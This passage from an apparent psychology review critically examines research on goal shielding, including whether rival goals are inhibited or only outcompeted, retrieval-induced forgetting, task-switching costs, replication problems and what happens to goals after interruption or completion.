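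The study provides good evidence that merely thinking about an important goal doesn't produce the effect, but it is less clear that the perceived conflict with studying caused it. Answering questions about the harm Facebook does may have made it seem unpleasant in general, and students might have looked away for that reason. A third group could have written about another drawback of Facebook, such as quarrels with relatives. If those students had also looked away, the conflict with studying would not be needed to explain the result.

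In the last study, the researchers created temptations by teaching 49 students that they could win tokens by pressing the space bar when they saw an E or an F. Coloured frames then showed which letter would win tokens and which would lose them, and the two letters kept switching roles. Between these trials, the students did an attention task in which the letters appeared as cues but could not win them anything.

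The students attended more to the letter that currently won tokens than to neutral letters or the losing letter. Their attention to the losing letter did not differ reliably from their attention to neutral letters, so they stopped favouring a formerly rewarding letter within a single session but did not avoid it. Vogt and colleagues point out that the students had to remember the losing letter because it might win tokens again a minute later. The losing letter also did harm as well as earning nothing, and attention might have fallen just as far for a letter that had merely stopped earning tokens.

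Vogt and colleagues conclude that self-control may depend less on the ability to inhibit temptations than on noticing when something is harmful to one's goals. The attention results fit this view, although none of the studies measured whether people went on to study more or use Facebook less. If the view is right, shielding should fail when people don't notice a conflict. Myrseth and Fishbach argued in 2009 that people often miss the conflict when they treat an indulgence as a one-off. For example, a student who thinks about each party separately may never see a conflict with their degree, because one party is unlikely to ruin it.

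### What a shielded person misses

Shielding a goal can be dangerous because it can make a person miss a threat. Goschke and Dreisbach (2008), in *Conflict-Triggered Goal Shielding*, give the example of someone preparing a talk when there is a smell of fire. She needs to keep distractions out, but she also needs background monitoring, their term for watching for anything that should make her stop. Stronger shielding makes her more likely to miss the smell, while more monitoring makes her easier to distract.

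Goschke and Dreisbach tested whether response conflict, in which two incompatible actions are active at the same moment, shifts people towards shielding. Earlier studies had found that distractors interfere less with responses just after a trial with such a conflict. According to an influential theory by Botvinick and colleagues, the anterior cingulate cortex, in the middle of the frontal lobe, detects the conflict, and the prefrontal cortex then strengthens the current goal. Almost all the evidence concerned the next trial, and some researchers thought memory of the previous stimulus could explain it. Goschke and Dreisbach looked for extra shielding on the conflict trial itself.

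They tested 40 students in Dresden. On each trial, an arrow appeared above, below, left or right of the centre of the screen and pointed up, down, left or right. Half the students pressed a key for the arrow's location and ignored its direction, and the other half did the reverse. All of them also had to watch for a rare cue and press the space bar instead when it appeared. Remembering to do this is called prospective memory, which a person also uses when she remembers to buy bread as she passes the bakery on her way home.

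Suppose a student's main task is to report the location, but she also has to press the space bar for any arrow that points down. She might see trials like these.

| Arrow | Do location and direction conflict? | Correct key |
|---|---|---|
| On the left, pointing left | No | Left |
| On the left, pointing right | Yes | Left |
| At the bottom, pointing down | No | Space bar |
| On the left, pointing down | Yes | Space bar |

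If she presses "left" on the last of these, she has missed the cue. Goschke and Dreisbach predicted that she would miss this cue more often than the downward arrow at the bottom, because the conflict would make her shield the main task.

In other blocks, the cue was any arrow at the bottom of the screen, whichever way it pointed. This student was already attending to location for the main task. Shielding that task should therefore do less harm here, because it means ignoring only the arrow's direction. The key prediction was that conflict would cause more misses when the cue depended on the feature the main task ignored.

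Each student did six blocks of 204 trials. Each block had six cues, three on trials with a conflict and three on trials without one, with at least 11 ordinary trials between cues. Cues appeared on about 3 per cent of trials, so the students could easily become absorbed in the main task.

As expected, conflict slowed responses in the main task by 28 or 38 milliseconds, depending on the type of cue. Students also missed more cues on conflict trials, and many more when the cue depended on the ignored feature. Conflict increased misses most when the cue depended on that feature, as Goschke and Dreisbach had predicted. This last effect accounted for 14 per cent of the variation left after removing the other effects, compared with 32 per cent for conflict and 57 per cent for the type of cue.

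The combination counts against two simpler explanations. One is that conflict trials were harder and left less attention for spotting cues. The other is that a downward arrow at the bottom suggests "down" twice, so it reminds people of the cue more strongly than a downward arrow on the left. Either explanation predicts equally many extra misses for both types of cue. Goschke and Dreisbach concede that difficulty could explain the result if it made people strengthen the current goal or inhibit irrelevant information, but that would only restate their own hypothesis.

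Their argument is good but not conclusive, because the two types of cue differed in another way. A student who reports location and watches for arrows at the bottom never needs the "bottom" key in those blocks, so she can treat the space bar as its replacement and the cue as part of the main task. Such cues may have been so easy to spot that conflict could add few misses, whatever its effect on shielding. Each student also saw only nine cues of each kind, so each student's miss rate was a rough estimate.

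The same experiment suggests that students still had the cue in mind. They responded more slowly to ordinary arrows that resembled the cue, especially when the cue depended on the ignored feature. For example, when the cue was any arrow at the bottom, a downward arrow on the left resembled it because both involve "down". Goschke and Dreisbach suggest that these arrows caught students' attention and made them check whether the cue had appeared. This makes it more plausible that Veling and van Knippenberg's students were checking too. So an intention can be active enough to slow people down when they see something like its cue, and they can still miss the cue itself.

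Goschke and Dreisbach suggest two ways shielding could have produced the misses. The students may have searched less actively for cues, or they may have inhibited their memory of the cue so that seeing it no longer brought the instruction to mind. The data fit both explanations, as well as a model in which the current goal grows stronger and outcompetes other representations. In all three cases, conflict would make people less likely to notice a reason to switch.

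The Dresden experiment is good evidence that people can miss a prearranged signal just when their current task becomes difficult. However, the difficulty came from awkward arrows, which are very different from a conflict between two things a person cares about. It is a reasonable guess that a student struggling with a hard proof is more likely to forget to phone her mother, but someone would have to test that.

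### How mood and stress shift the balance

How much monitoring is worthwhile depends on the surroundings. Suppose reading a message uses up two minutes of our student's concentration, and one message in 50 contains something worth an hour to her, such as a change to the syllabus. Reading 50 messages would take 100 minutes and gain her 60, so she should ignore them. If one in 20 were that useful, she would spend 40 minutes to gain 60, so she should read them.

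In a 2023 conference paper, *Modulation of the Shielding-Shifting Balance by Instruction and Reward*, Bartossek, Möschl and colleagues describe a theory that people adjust the balance between shielding a goal and shifting to another as demands change. They tried to move this balance with instructions and rewards. Mood and stress may also move it, whether or not that suits the situation.

Dreisbach and Goschke studied cheerful moods in *How Positive Affect Modulates Cognitive Control* (2004). People responded to an item in one colour and ignored an item in another, and after a while the experimenters changed the target colour. Seeing pleasant pictures before each trial made the change easier when the item to ignore now had the old target colour, because people let go of the old rule more readily. But the pictures made the change harder when the item to ignore had a new colour, because the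 novelty distracted people. Both effects are what we would expect if a good mood weakens shielding.

Acute stress seems to strengthen shielding but make people less flexible. In *Inflexibly Focused under Stress* (2011), Plessow, Fischer and colleagues had some volunteers speak and do mental arithmetic in front of an unresponsive panel, while others went through a calmer procedure. Everyone then did a task in which the location of a stimulus could conflict with the correct response. The stressed volunteers kept interference low throughout but adjusted less to the previous trial. This difference was absent right after the stress and grew with time. A student who has had a bad shock in the morning might therefore concentrate well that afternoon but be slow to notice that she is revising the wrong chapter.

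Stability and flexibility do not seem to be opposite ends of a single scale, although both sets of results could suggest that they are. If they were, anything that made people better at ignoring distractions would make them worse at switching tasks. Geddert and Egner tested this in *No Need to Choose* (2022) by separately varying how often distractors conflicted with the correct response and how often people had to switch tasks. People became better at dealing with conflict when it was frequent and better at switching when switches were frequent, and getting better at one did not make them worse at the other.

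So people can be stable and flexible at once, at least when they have practice at a task and can learn what it demands. This is compatible with the findings on mood and stress, which may change both abilities together even if the two aren't opposites by nature. But it weakens a common inference from Goschke and Dreisbach's experiment, that shielding must always reduce a person's awareness of everything else. The students in that experiment missed more cues when conflict made them shield, but a person might learn to ignore messages about parties and still notice a fire alarm.

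### Plans that name the distraction

A person can also plan in advance how to resist temptation. Peter Gollwitzer calls an if-then plan an implementation intention because it specifies when and how someone will carry out a goal. A student whose goal is to revise on Saturday might add the plan, "If I start thinking about the party, then I will ignore the thought and go back to my notes." This ties a particular response to a particular situation, so once she has made the plan, the situation should trigger the response with little further thought, much as Ach supposed.

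Achtziger, Gollwitzer and Sheeran tested such plans outside the laboratory in *Implementation Intentions and Shielding Goal Pursuit From Unwanted Thoughts and Feelings* (2008). In one study, people who wanted to eat less of an unhealthy snack planned to ignore any thought of it. They ate less of it than people with the same goal but no plan. In the other study, tennis players planned how to deal with states that might upset their game, such as feeling tired or nervous. They played better than players who had only resolved to do well.

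The researchers decided who would form a plan, so initial differences in commitment probably don't explain the results. Eating less and playing better are evidence that shielding is beneficial, but they don't show that it makes rival goals less accessible. The dieters may have thought about snacks as often as before but dealt with each thought more quickly. Having a plan can also reduce thoughts about an unfinished goal, which is a separate effect.

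A plan of this sort might have fewer drawbacks than shielding against everything, because it covers only one distraction and gives the student no reason to ignore a message about the syllabus. But she still has to notice the situation the plan covers. Goschke and Dreisbach gave their students a rule of the same form (if the arrow points down, press the space bar), and the students missed more of the arrows when the main task became difficult, even though they knew the rule. They had not rehearsed it the way people do in studies of if-then plans, and rehearsal may help. Still, a plan for dealing with a thought about the party is easier to carry out than a plan for stopping work, because the first supports what the student is already doing and the second has to interrupt it.

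## Whether rivals are inhibited or only outcompeted

Goschke and Dreisbach could not tell whether their students missed cues because they had inhibited their memory of the cues or because the main task had become strong enough to outcompete it. Most of the evidence on goal shielding is ambiguous in the same way. Our student may find it hard to think of the party because the thought has been inhibited, or only because she is thinking so much about the exam.

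Suppose a student's exam and party goals both have a resting activation of 10, and sitting down to revise raises the exam goal to 16. If the two goals only compete, the party goal is now the weaker one but stays at 10. If revising inhibits the party goal, it drops below its resting level, perhaps to 7. Now suppose the lecturer cancels the exam, and the exam goal falls back to 10 at once. Under competition, the party goal no longer has a stronger rival, so the party should come to mind as easily as it did before she started revising. Under inhibition, the party goal is still at 7, and she should be slow to think of the party until it recovers.

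Inhibition predicts that a rival falls below a neutral baseline and that the effect outlasts the competition, while competition alone predicts neither. These predictions are hard to test because a strong exam goal could delay her response to "party" even if the party were still at 10, and an apparent after-effect could come from an exam goal that has not yet faded. The most useful experiments are those in which competition predicts no slowing or forgetting, or predicts the opposite.

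### Forgetting caused by remembering

Much of the argument about inhibition concerns retrieval-induced forgetting, the finding that recalling some things makes related things harder to recall. *A progress report on the inhibitory account of retrieval-induced forgetting* (Storm and Levy, 2012) describes the standard experiment. People study pairs such as "fruit–lemon", "fruit–banana" and "metal–iron", with six items from each of eight categories. They then practise recalling half the items from half the categories, for instance by completing "fruit–le". After a short delay, they try to recall everything. They practised neither "banana" nor "iron", but they remember "banana" less well because they practised other fruits and no metals.

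People recall "banana" less well than the metals, which are the neutral baseline. Competition could still explain this, because practice strengthens the link between "fruit" and "lemon", so "lemon" may come to mind first and block "banana". Anderson and Spellman (1995), in *On the Status of Inhibitory Mechanisms in Cognition*, accepted that competition can often explain effects that researchers credit to inhibition, but they reported forgetting that they thought it could not explain. In their experiment, people studied "tomato" as an example of something red and then practised recalling a different red thing. If practice only strengthens that other thing's link to "red", people should have no trouble recalling "tomato" from a cue unrelated to redness. According to Storm and Levy, researchers have found forgetting even with such independent cues, which suggests that the memory itself has become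 less accessible.

The competition account also predicts that people will forget "banana" more as practice strengthens "lemon", but often they don't. Studying "fruit–lemon" again strengthens it about as much as practising recall does, but typically causes no forgetting of "banana". And people forget just as much when experimenters make the practice task impossible, so that they recall nothing and strengthen nothing. Storm and Levy argue that trying to recall something sets off the competition, and that inhibition follows whether or not the attempt succeeds.

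Storm and Levy acknowledge exceptions. In some experiments, strengthening alone caused forgetting, and Raaijmakers and Jakab have argued that extra study may strengthen the link from the category to the item less than recall practice does. Storm and Levy think that competition and inhibition may both contribute every time. This is reasonable, but it makes their account hard to refute, because evidence of competition also counts as evidence of what triggers inhibition.

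McCulloch and colleagues applied the idea to goals. In two experiments, people repeatedly recalled one means to a goal, and competing means became harder to access. The result depended on how the goals and means were connected. If the student keeps thinking of past papers as her way to revise, she may therefore find it harder to think of another way to reach the same goal, such as asking a classmate to test her. They propose that recalling a goal inhibits rival goals in the same way, but their experiments on means do not establish this.

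The proposal also fits some shielding results better than others. If the student asks herself what to do on Saturday and answers "revise", she has recalled one option over another, much as people do when they complete "fruit–le". After many Saturdays, the party might become harder to recall. In the lexical decision experiments, however, participants only saw a word for their focal goal, which is closer to extra study than to recall. Retrieval-induced forgetting can explain the slowing in those experiments only if seeing "exam" for a fraction of a second makes a student retrieve her goal.

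Memory research may help to explain why people suppress helpful goals less. When a team led by Butler failed to find retrieval-induced forgetting with cues specific to each item, Goodmon and Anderson suggested that the practised and unpractised items were already linked in meaning, and that these links protected the unpractised ones. Similarly, the goal of a good night's sleep may escape suppression because the student already connects it with doing well in the exam.

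### Looking for inhibition in the brain

Behaviour alone had not settled the question, so Wimber and colleagues used brain scans in a 2015 experiment, which Potter, Huszar and Huber (2018) describe and reanalyse in *Does inhibition cause forgetting after selective retrieval?*. People learned to associate a word such as "sand" with one picture, such as Marilyn Monroe, and then with a second, such as a hat. In the scanner, they saw each word four times and each time tried to visualise its first picture.

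With each round, their brain activity became more like the pattern that the Monroe picture produced and less like the pattern for the hat. In visual areas, it came to resemble the pattern for the hat even less than the patterns for other objects. Afterwards, people tried to pick out the hat they had studied from a pair of very similar hats. They did worse at this than with comparable pictures whose words they had not practised. Wimber and colleagues seemed to have watched the brain inhibit a memory and then found that people had forgotten it.

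Potter and colleagues point out that a pattern below baseline does not necessarily mean inhibition, because people might avoid thinking of the hat while still letting other objects come to mind. They also argue that if suppression causes forgetting, people should at least forget the competing pictures more than the practised ones. In the original analysis, people did, but the difference was barely significant (p = .041) and depended on how the researchers had scored missing answers.

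People had 3.5 seconds to choose between two pictures and ran out of time on 4.7 per cent of trials. Wimber and colleagues had counted these trials as errors, although someone who remembers nothing will still choose correctly half the time. The missed trials didn't look like slow errors either, since the slowest actual error came almost a second before the deadline. People ran out of time about equally often with practised pictures and their baseline (4.9 and 4.6 per cent of trials), but more often with competing pictures than with theirs (5.2 and 2.7 per cent). Counting every missed trial as an error therefore exaggerated the forgetting of competing pictures. When Potter and colleagues left these trials out, or scored them as guesses, the difference in memory between competing pictures and their baseline was no longer reliable.

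They then repeated the behavioural part of the experiment twice and found no forgetting either time. In the first attempt, a programming mistake gave every participant the same assignment of pictures to conditions, which made the data harder to analyse. Still, the two failed replications and the reanalysis together leave little support for the claim that the brain patterns show inhibition causing people to forget. They don't cast doubt on retrieval-induced forgetting in general, which Storm and Levy could support with nearly 200 published studies.

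### Returning to a task

Mayr and Keele (2000), in *Changing internal constraints on action*, devised a test for which competition and inhibition predict opposite results. Suppose the student switches between maths problems (A), French vocabulary (B) and history dates (C). In the order A-B-A, she returns to maths after a single French question. In the order C-B-A, she has been away from maths for longer. If tasks only compete, returning to maths should be easier in A-B-A, because maths is still fresh in her mind. If switching to French required her to inhibit maths, returning should be harder in A-B-A, because the inhibition has had less time to wear off.

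In six experiments, Mayr and Keele found that people are slower to return to a task they have just left (A-B-A) than to one they left longer ago (C-B-A). They called this backward inhibition. It occurred even when people had planned the order of tasks in advance, so surprise at having to return so soon is not a good explanation.

Memory might explain the A-B-A effect without any inhibition. Each time the student does a maths problem, she may store a record of the question and her answer. When she returns to maths, she recalls the latest record, and if the new question needs a different answer, the old one interferes. That record is more recent in A-B-A, so it could interfere more.

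Mayr tested this explanation in 2002. People saw a circle in one corner of a square, and a cue told them to imagine moving it horizontally, vertically or diagonally. They then pressed the key for the corner where it would end up. Sometimes the circle was in the same corner both times they applied a rule, so the answer they remembered was correct. If memory alone caused the slowing, people should have been faster on these trials in A-B-A than in C-B-A. They were slower, and Mayr found no reliable difference in the slowing between trials where the old answer was right and trials where it was wrong.

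Grange, Kowalczyk and O'Loughlin repeated this test in *The Effect of Episodic Retrieval on Inhibition in Task Switching* and did find a difference. The table shows how much longer people took in A-B-A than in C-B-A.

| Experiment | People | Old answer still right | Old answer now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words as cues | 76 | 48 ms | 86 ms |
| Arrows or shapes as cues | 66 | 20 ms | 70 ms |
| Shapes as cues, letters instead of circles | 25 | 29 ms | 108 ms |

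When the old answer was still right, people slowed by between about a quarter and just over half as much as when it was wrong. So memory explains much of the slowing, but some remains even when memory should help. In the experiment with arrows and shapes, however, people were also 1.28 percentage points more accurate in A-B-A when the old answer was right, so some of the remaining 20 milliseconds may come from people responding more carefully.

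The same experiment suggests that unclear cues, such as a hexagon that means "vertical", mostly increase interference from memory. Researchers knew that the A-B-A cost was larger with such cues, and thought people needed more inhibition for them. With shapes instead of arrows, the cost rose from 30 to 109 milliseconds when the old answer was wrong, but only from 13 to 26 when it was right.

Schuch and Keppler (2022), in *N-2 Repetition Costs in Task Switching*, argue that the part of the cost that survives probably understates inhibition. When the old answer is right, memory speeds people up while inhibition slows them down, so the two effects partly cancel out. They also object that people in C-B-A have done task A before too, only longer ago, and may also recall that occasion. They therefore compared each trial with the last time the person had done the same task, however long ago. In a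 reanalysis and a new experiment, they found signs of both interference from memory and inhibition. People also did better the longer they had been away from a task, as expected if inhibition fades. But unlike Grange and colleagues, they found no reliable change in the A-B-A cost when the earlier occasion matched the current one.

Other studies suggest that inhibition plays a smaller role. Gade et al. (2017) had people switch between memorised lists in eight experiments. They concluded that memory of earlier trials contributed so much to the cost that it was questionable whether the cost reflected inhibition. Grange (2019) varied the pause between trials and found that the part of the cost he attributed to inhibition disappeared when the pause was longer.

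The A-B-A cost is still some of the best evidence for an after-effect, because simple competition predicts the opposite. But the cost is brief, and it concerns a task people have just given up, whereas goal shielding concerns rivals they may not have started on. If backward inhibition applies to goals, it could even work against the focal goal. A student who stops revising to answer a message would inhibit the revision and then be slower to return to it.

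### Goals that stay active after a switch

If people inhibit a goal when they leave it, things connected with that goal should be easy to ignore afterwards. Senftleben, Frisch and colleagues (2025) found in *Continuous goal representations* that they can be harder to ignore. People saw two digits in different colours and had to say whether the one in the target colour was larger or smaller than 5. After seven to nine trials, the colours changed. In the first experiment, people did worst when the old target colour became the colour to ignore. They did better when the colour to ignore was only similar to the old target, and better still when it was very different.

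Senftleben and colleagues conclude that an old goal remains active after a switch and that its activation spreads to similar colours. They also looked for a zone of inhibition around the goal, of the kind some studies of attention and working memory have found. If people inhibit the colours most easily confused with the goal, then when the goal is red they should find orange easier to ignore than a colour further from red. None of the three experiments showed this, even when the colours differed by only 10 degrees on a colour wheel.

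The evidence for lingering activation is stronger than the evidence against inhibition. An inhibitory zone might exist but be too narrow or too weak for this task to detect. The third experiment had only 15 participants. The similarity of the colour to ignore had no reliable effect in that experiment, and the influence of old goals weakened over four hours of practice.

These findings are compatible with backward inhibition if inhibition reduces the activation of an old task without removing it. Colours and tasks may also behave differently, since people in this study kept making the same judgement about digits after every switch. The results make it more puzzling that people are slower to think of substitutes for an active goal. If activation simply spread to whatever resembles that goal, substitutes should be easier to think of. Either something inhibits them, or sharing a purpose is a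 very different kind of similarity from being nearly the same colour.

### Slowed by inhibition or by checking

Veling and van Knippenberg took students' slow responses to "grape" as a sign that the word had become less accessible. But Goschke and Dreisbach thought their students responded slowly to arrows resembling the cue because they were checking them, which would mean the arrows stood out more than before.

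The timing of the word experiment counts against checking. Students had 1.5 seconds after judging each word to press the space bar, so they could have identified "grape" as a word first and checked the list afterwards. But checking should also slow people down for the words on the list, since they have to recognise "peach" as one of them. In the second experiment, students did take 28 milliseconds longer for those words than for the animals. In the first, the difference was only 4 milliseconds, but the words on the list appeared four times each and the animals only twice. People usually recognise a word faster when they have just seen it, so the repetition could have hidden some slowing.

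A task would distinguish the two explanations if they predicted different results for it. While the students are still waiting for "peach", an experimenter could flash "grape" on one side of the screen and "lion" on the other, then replace one of the words with a p or a q and ask which letter it was. If "grape" catches the students' attention, they should identify the letter faster when it replaces "grape" than when it replaces "lion". If they have inhibited "grape", they should be no faster when the letter replaces it, and might even be slower.

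Wentura and Wirth, in *Attentional Priority for Temporary Goals*, used this kind of task with pictures. They explain that it is better to ask people which letter appeared than where it appeared, because a picture at the top of the screen may prepare them to press the "top" key even if they haven't shifted their attention to it. Vogt and colleagues' Chicago study of leisure pictures has this weakness, because the students reported which side the square was on, but their Facebook study in Reading avoids it by having students classify a pair of dots. The letter task may also be able to detect avoidance, since people in Wentura and Wirth's experiment responded more slowly to letters that replaced threatening pictures than to letters that replaced neutral ones.

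The experimenter could also look for an after-effect by cancelling the instruction about the space bar and timing the students again. They would no longer have a reason to check "grape", so any remaining slowness would point to inhibition. A habit of checking might survive for a few trials, though, so it would also help to test their memory with an independent cue, such as "used to make wine". If "grape" itself has become less accessible, students should struggle to recall it even from a cue that does not bring peaches to mind.

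### Inhibition as an outcome

Werner and colleagues offer a different way out of the dispute by treating inhibition as an outcome, which people could reach by other means. For example, people told to inhibit their desire for unhealthy food distract themselves or think of something unappetising about the food, and then mistake this for inhibition. In a stop-signal task, where people have to hold back a key press when they hear a sound, those who prepare for the sound do better. On this view, researchers should study these strategies instead of a general power to inhibit.

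Werner and colleagues also question the usual tests of inhibition. Analyses of people's scores suggest that these tests may measure little more than general processing speed. Training people to stop responding to particular cues has had no appreciable effect on problems such as drinking, gambling and overeating. Werner and colleagues think that what researchers call inhibition may often be an ability to select some processes over others, which is close to what this report calls competition without inhibition. They accept, however, that neurons inhibit one another and that stopping a movement may be an exception.

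The proposal works well for deliberate self-control. If the student "inhibits" the thought of the party by turning her phone face down, we still need to explain why that helps. The proposal works less well for the response times in shielding experiments, because a student who is 20 milliseconds slower to recognise "party" was not trying to be slow and had no time to distract herself between the prime and the target. Calling the delay an outcome leaves open whether her party goal fell below its resting level.

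Researchers' disagreement over how to define inhibition is not a reason to abandon the concept. Storm and Levy had already distinguished two uses of the word. Some researchers use "inhibition" to mean only that performance fell below a baseline, which describes a result without explaining it. Storm and Levy reserve it for a process that acts directly on a memory to make it less accessible, and they specify findings that would support such a process, including forgetting from independent cues. Researchers can then share a definition even if they disagree about whether those findings hold up. The evidence so far supports a limited role for inhibition in memory and task switching, but has not established that it helps shield whole goals.

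### How reliable the effects are

Harris and colleagues failed to replicate achievement priming, which gives some reason to doubt that goal-shielding effects are real. Veling and van Knippenberg had cited the original experiments as an example of how things people see can trigger goals. In the first replication attempt, with 98 people, those who saw achievement words did slightly worse on average than those who saw neutral words, but the difference was not reliable. Bargh's group had reported a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, so Harris and colleagues added one in their second attempt, with 66 people, and again found no reliable difference. They concluded that research on goal priming in general needs sceptical scrutiny.

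Goals that experimenters give people openly seem to have more dependable effects. In a 2013 experiment by Vogt and colleagues, people had to press a key whenever they saw a particular picture. Between these trials, that picture attracted their attention even when it appeared next to a threatening one. Wentura and Wirth replicated the effect in a preregistered study of 35 students. The effect was smaller but still present when other students had to identify letters instead of reporting locations, so the original effect probably came partly from the way people responded and partly from a real shift of attention.

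This supports the claim that an active goal directs people's attention to things connected with it. It provides much less evidence about shielding, because a goal picture can attract attention without its rivals being inhibited. The students also knew their goal and had to keep acting on it, whereas participants in priming studies may not realise that a word has reminded them of a goal.

The experiments in *Forgetting all else* need direct replication, in which an independent team repeats the original procedure as closely as possible. Köpetz's experiments are not direct replications, because they came from the same research group and tested a different question. Veling and van Knippenberg's experiments aren't either, because they used words in place of whole goals.

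A replication would need more people than these studies had. Veling and van Knippenberg analysed data from 71 students in their first experiment. Judging by their test statistic, a repeat with 71 students would detect the effect only about two times in three, even if the true effect is as large as the one they measured. An 80 per cent chance would require about 105 students. The true effect could well be smaller, because results that only just reach significance tend to be overestimates. A study of whole goals would probably need still more people, because researchers would have to subtract the slowing for ordinary words from the slowing for rivals, and each measurement adds its own error.

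## What ends the suppression

A replication that timed people's access to whole goals could keep timing it after they had finished with the focal goal. By Monday afternoon the student's exam is over, and she gains nothing by keeping her friends out of mind. If she has been shielding the exam, her other goals should now become easier to think of again. This could also happen earlier, if she makes a firm plan to finish revising on Sunday, decides that she has made enough progress, or gives up on passing. Psychologists have studied each of these possibilities, but they have mostly measured the focal goal and seldom its rivals.

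When someone stops pursuing a goal, that goal can become less accessible and its rivals can become more accessible. Either change could happen without the other, though writers often treat them as one event. Suppose again that both goals have a resting activation of 10, and that revising raises the exam goal to 16 and pushes the goal of seeing friends down to 7. After the exam, either goal could return to 10 without the other doing so.

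| After the exam | Exam goal | Goal of seeing friends |
|---|---|---|
| The exam goal returns to rest but its rival stays suppressed | 10 | 7 |
| Both goals return to rest | 10 | 10 |
| The exam goal drops below its resting level | 6 | 10 |
| The rival rises above its resting level | 10 | 14 |

Timing only exam words would give the same result whether the rival was at 7, 10 or 14. The difference between the goals is 4 in both of the last two rows, so measuring only that difference would not show which row has the unusually active rival.

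### Tasks that people leave unfinished

Lewin's idea that a goal creates a tension that lasts until the person meets the goal implies that an interrupted task should keep affecting the person. Two studies inspired by him tested this. In 1927, Bluma Zeigarnik gave people about 20 small tasks, interrupted some of them and later asked which tasks they remembered. They recalled more of the unfinished ones. A year later, Maria Ovsiankina reported that people usually went back to interrupted tasks on their own when they had the chance.

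Ghibellini and Meier (2025), in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, combined 59 publications on the two effects. In the 38 that allowed a comparison of memory, people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every completed one, so they did not generally remember unfinished tasks better.

Zeigarnik's figure of 1.9 was much larger partly because she calculated each person's ratio of interrupted to completed tasks recalled, then averaged the ratios. Suppose one person recalls six interrupted tasks and three completed ones, and another recalls three interrupted and six completed. Their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, even though together they recalled nine of each. Dividing the average number of interrupted tasks recalled by the average number of completed ones avoids this distortion. For Zeigarnik's data this gives 1.61, still far above what most later researchers found.

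Ghibellini and Meier also compared the settings in which people did the tasks. The ratio was 1.07 when experimenters created a relaxed atmosphere and 0.88 when they presented the tasks as a test of ability. This fits poorly with Lewin's account, because people should care more about finishing a task that seems to measure their intelligence. Ghibellini and Meier suggest that some people find such settings threatening and so recall their successes instead.

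The evidence for resumption is better. Across 21 publications, people resumed interrupted tasks about 67 per cent of the time, with a range of 36 to 100 per cent across studies. Ghibellini and Meier compare this with a chance rate of 50 per cent, but there is no particular reason to expect half of people to resume a task by chance. Someone alone in a room with a puzzle may return to it out of boredom. A fairer baseline would be how often people return to a task they have already completed, since Reeve and colleagues found in 1986 that people can stay interested in a puzzle after solving it.

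In some of the older studies, people were less likely to resume a task when the alternative closely resembled it, as we would expect if a substitute can partly satisfy the original goal. In 1969, Malerstein found that some patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely impairs memory, resumed a puzzle they could not remember starting. Boredom may also explain this, since they had 20 minutes to fill, but if it doesn't, an unfinished goal can influence what people do even when they cannot recall it. A student who leaves her desk for the party might therefore return to her notes afterwards without having thought about them all evening.

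### Finishing the goal

*Aftereffects and Deactivation of Completed Prospective Memory Intentions* (Möschl, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) reviews 36 studies of what happens to an intention after people carry it out. The early studies suggested that people inhibit the completed intention. In Marsh, Hicks and Bink's 1998 procedure, people memorised two short scripts, such as setting a table and clearing a desk, and then learned which one they would have to perform. Before performing it, they recognised its words faster than words from the other script (Denzler et al., 2008, *How goal fulfillment decreases aggression*). After performing it, they recognised its words more slowly.

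The slowing is notable because people had just handled the things the words named, which would normally speed up recognition. But the comparison is between two scripts, so it can't establish which one changed. People may have inhibited the finished script, or the other script may have become more accessible once they no longer had to suppress it. Timing responses to words from neither script would separate these explanations. Similar procedures have also produced different results. Meilán found that a finished script returned to baseline, and Penningroth found that it stayed slightly more accessible than baseline.

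Förster, Liberman and Higgins (2005) had participants search a series of pictures for a particular combination that included a pair of glasses, without knowing when it would appear. Between sets of pictures, participants did a lexical decision task that included words related to glasses, such as "professor" and "read". These words were more accessible while people were still searching and less accessible than unrelated words once they had found the combination. The drop was larger when people expected to succeed and had an incentive, and it faded over time. If the result holds up, it is good evidence that completing a goal can temporarily reduce its accessibility below the resting level, and that the effect depends on motivation.

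Förster's later work gives reason for caution. In 2015, Retraction Watch reported in *Yet another investigation casts doubt on Forster's findings, he responds with outrage* that statisticians commissioned by the University of Amsterdam had found strong evidence of "low veracity" in eight of his papers. Many of the results were closer to a straight line than random variation should allow. A later article, *University requests 4th retraction for psychologist under fire*, reports three retractions and four expressions of concern. Förster has always denied manipulating data, and the American Psychological Association declined to retract two papers the university wanted withdrawn.

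The 2005 paper probably fell outside this investigation, which covered the articles Förster published during his years at Amsterdam (Liberman and Denzler, 2015, *Evidence can only strengthen a prior belief in low data veracity*). He arrived there in 2007, according to The Embassy of Good Science's *Fresh Misconduct Charges Hit Dutch Social Psychology*. The investigators therefore seem to have neither faulted nor cleared the paper.

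A broader analysis of Förster's work is also unfavourable. In *Jens Forster and the credibility crisis in social psychology* (2021), Replication Index, a blog that scrutinises psychologists' statistics, reports that 78 per cent of his published tests were significant. Given the strength of the evidence, 18 per cent should have been, with a plausible range of 9 to 47 per cent. A gap that large suggests selective reporting at the least, but the analysis covers his work as a whole, not the 2005 experiments specifically.

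Förster also co-authored the later studies that Möschl and colleagues cite for the same effect, which used words related to the cue. Until an independent group repeats the picture experiment, Marsh and his colleagues are a safer source for the claim that finished goals recede.

### Finished intentions that keep intruding

Most of the studies that Möschl and colleagues reviewed, however, suggest that an intention can keep affecting people after they no longer need to act on it. In these studies, people do a routine task and also press a special key whenever a certain cue appears. The experimenter then tells them they no longer need to press the key, but the cue keeps appearing. People often respond more slowly to the old cue than to an equally striking picture that was never a cue, and some press the special key by mistake. Outside the laboratory, someone might take a dose of medicine twice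 for the same reason.

These errors are more common when the cue is conspicuous, when people are tired or doing something else at the same time, and when the routine task is the same as before. Older adults make more of them. People who report poor action control, the ability Kuhl thought people need to protect a goal, are also slowed more by the old cue, so action control may also help people let go of a goal.

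Waiting doesn't seem to help much. The mistakes were no less common after a longer delay, at least over the 3 to 10 minutes that most of these studies lasted. But the slowing did shrink as people repeatedly gave the ordinary response to the old cue. If goals behave the same way, the student may stop reacting to the sight of her textbook because she has walked past it several times since the exam, not just because a week has passed.

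Möschl and colleagues try to reconcile the two sets of results by arguing that deactivation is a matter of degree and that different parts of an intention may fade at different rates. Ideas related to an action could fade quickly, while the link between a particular cue and key press lasts longer. This is plausible, since the studies that found inhibition mostly tested related words and the studies that found intrusion tested the cue itself.

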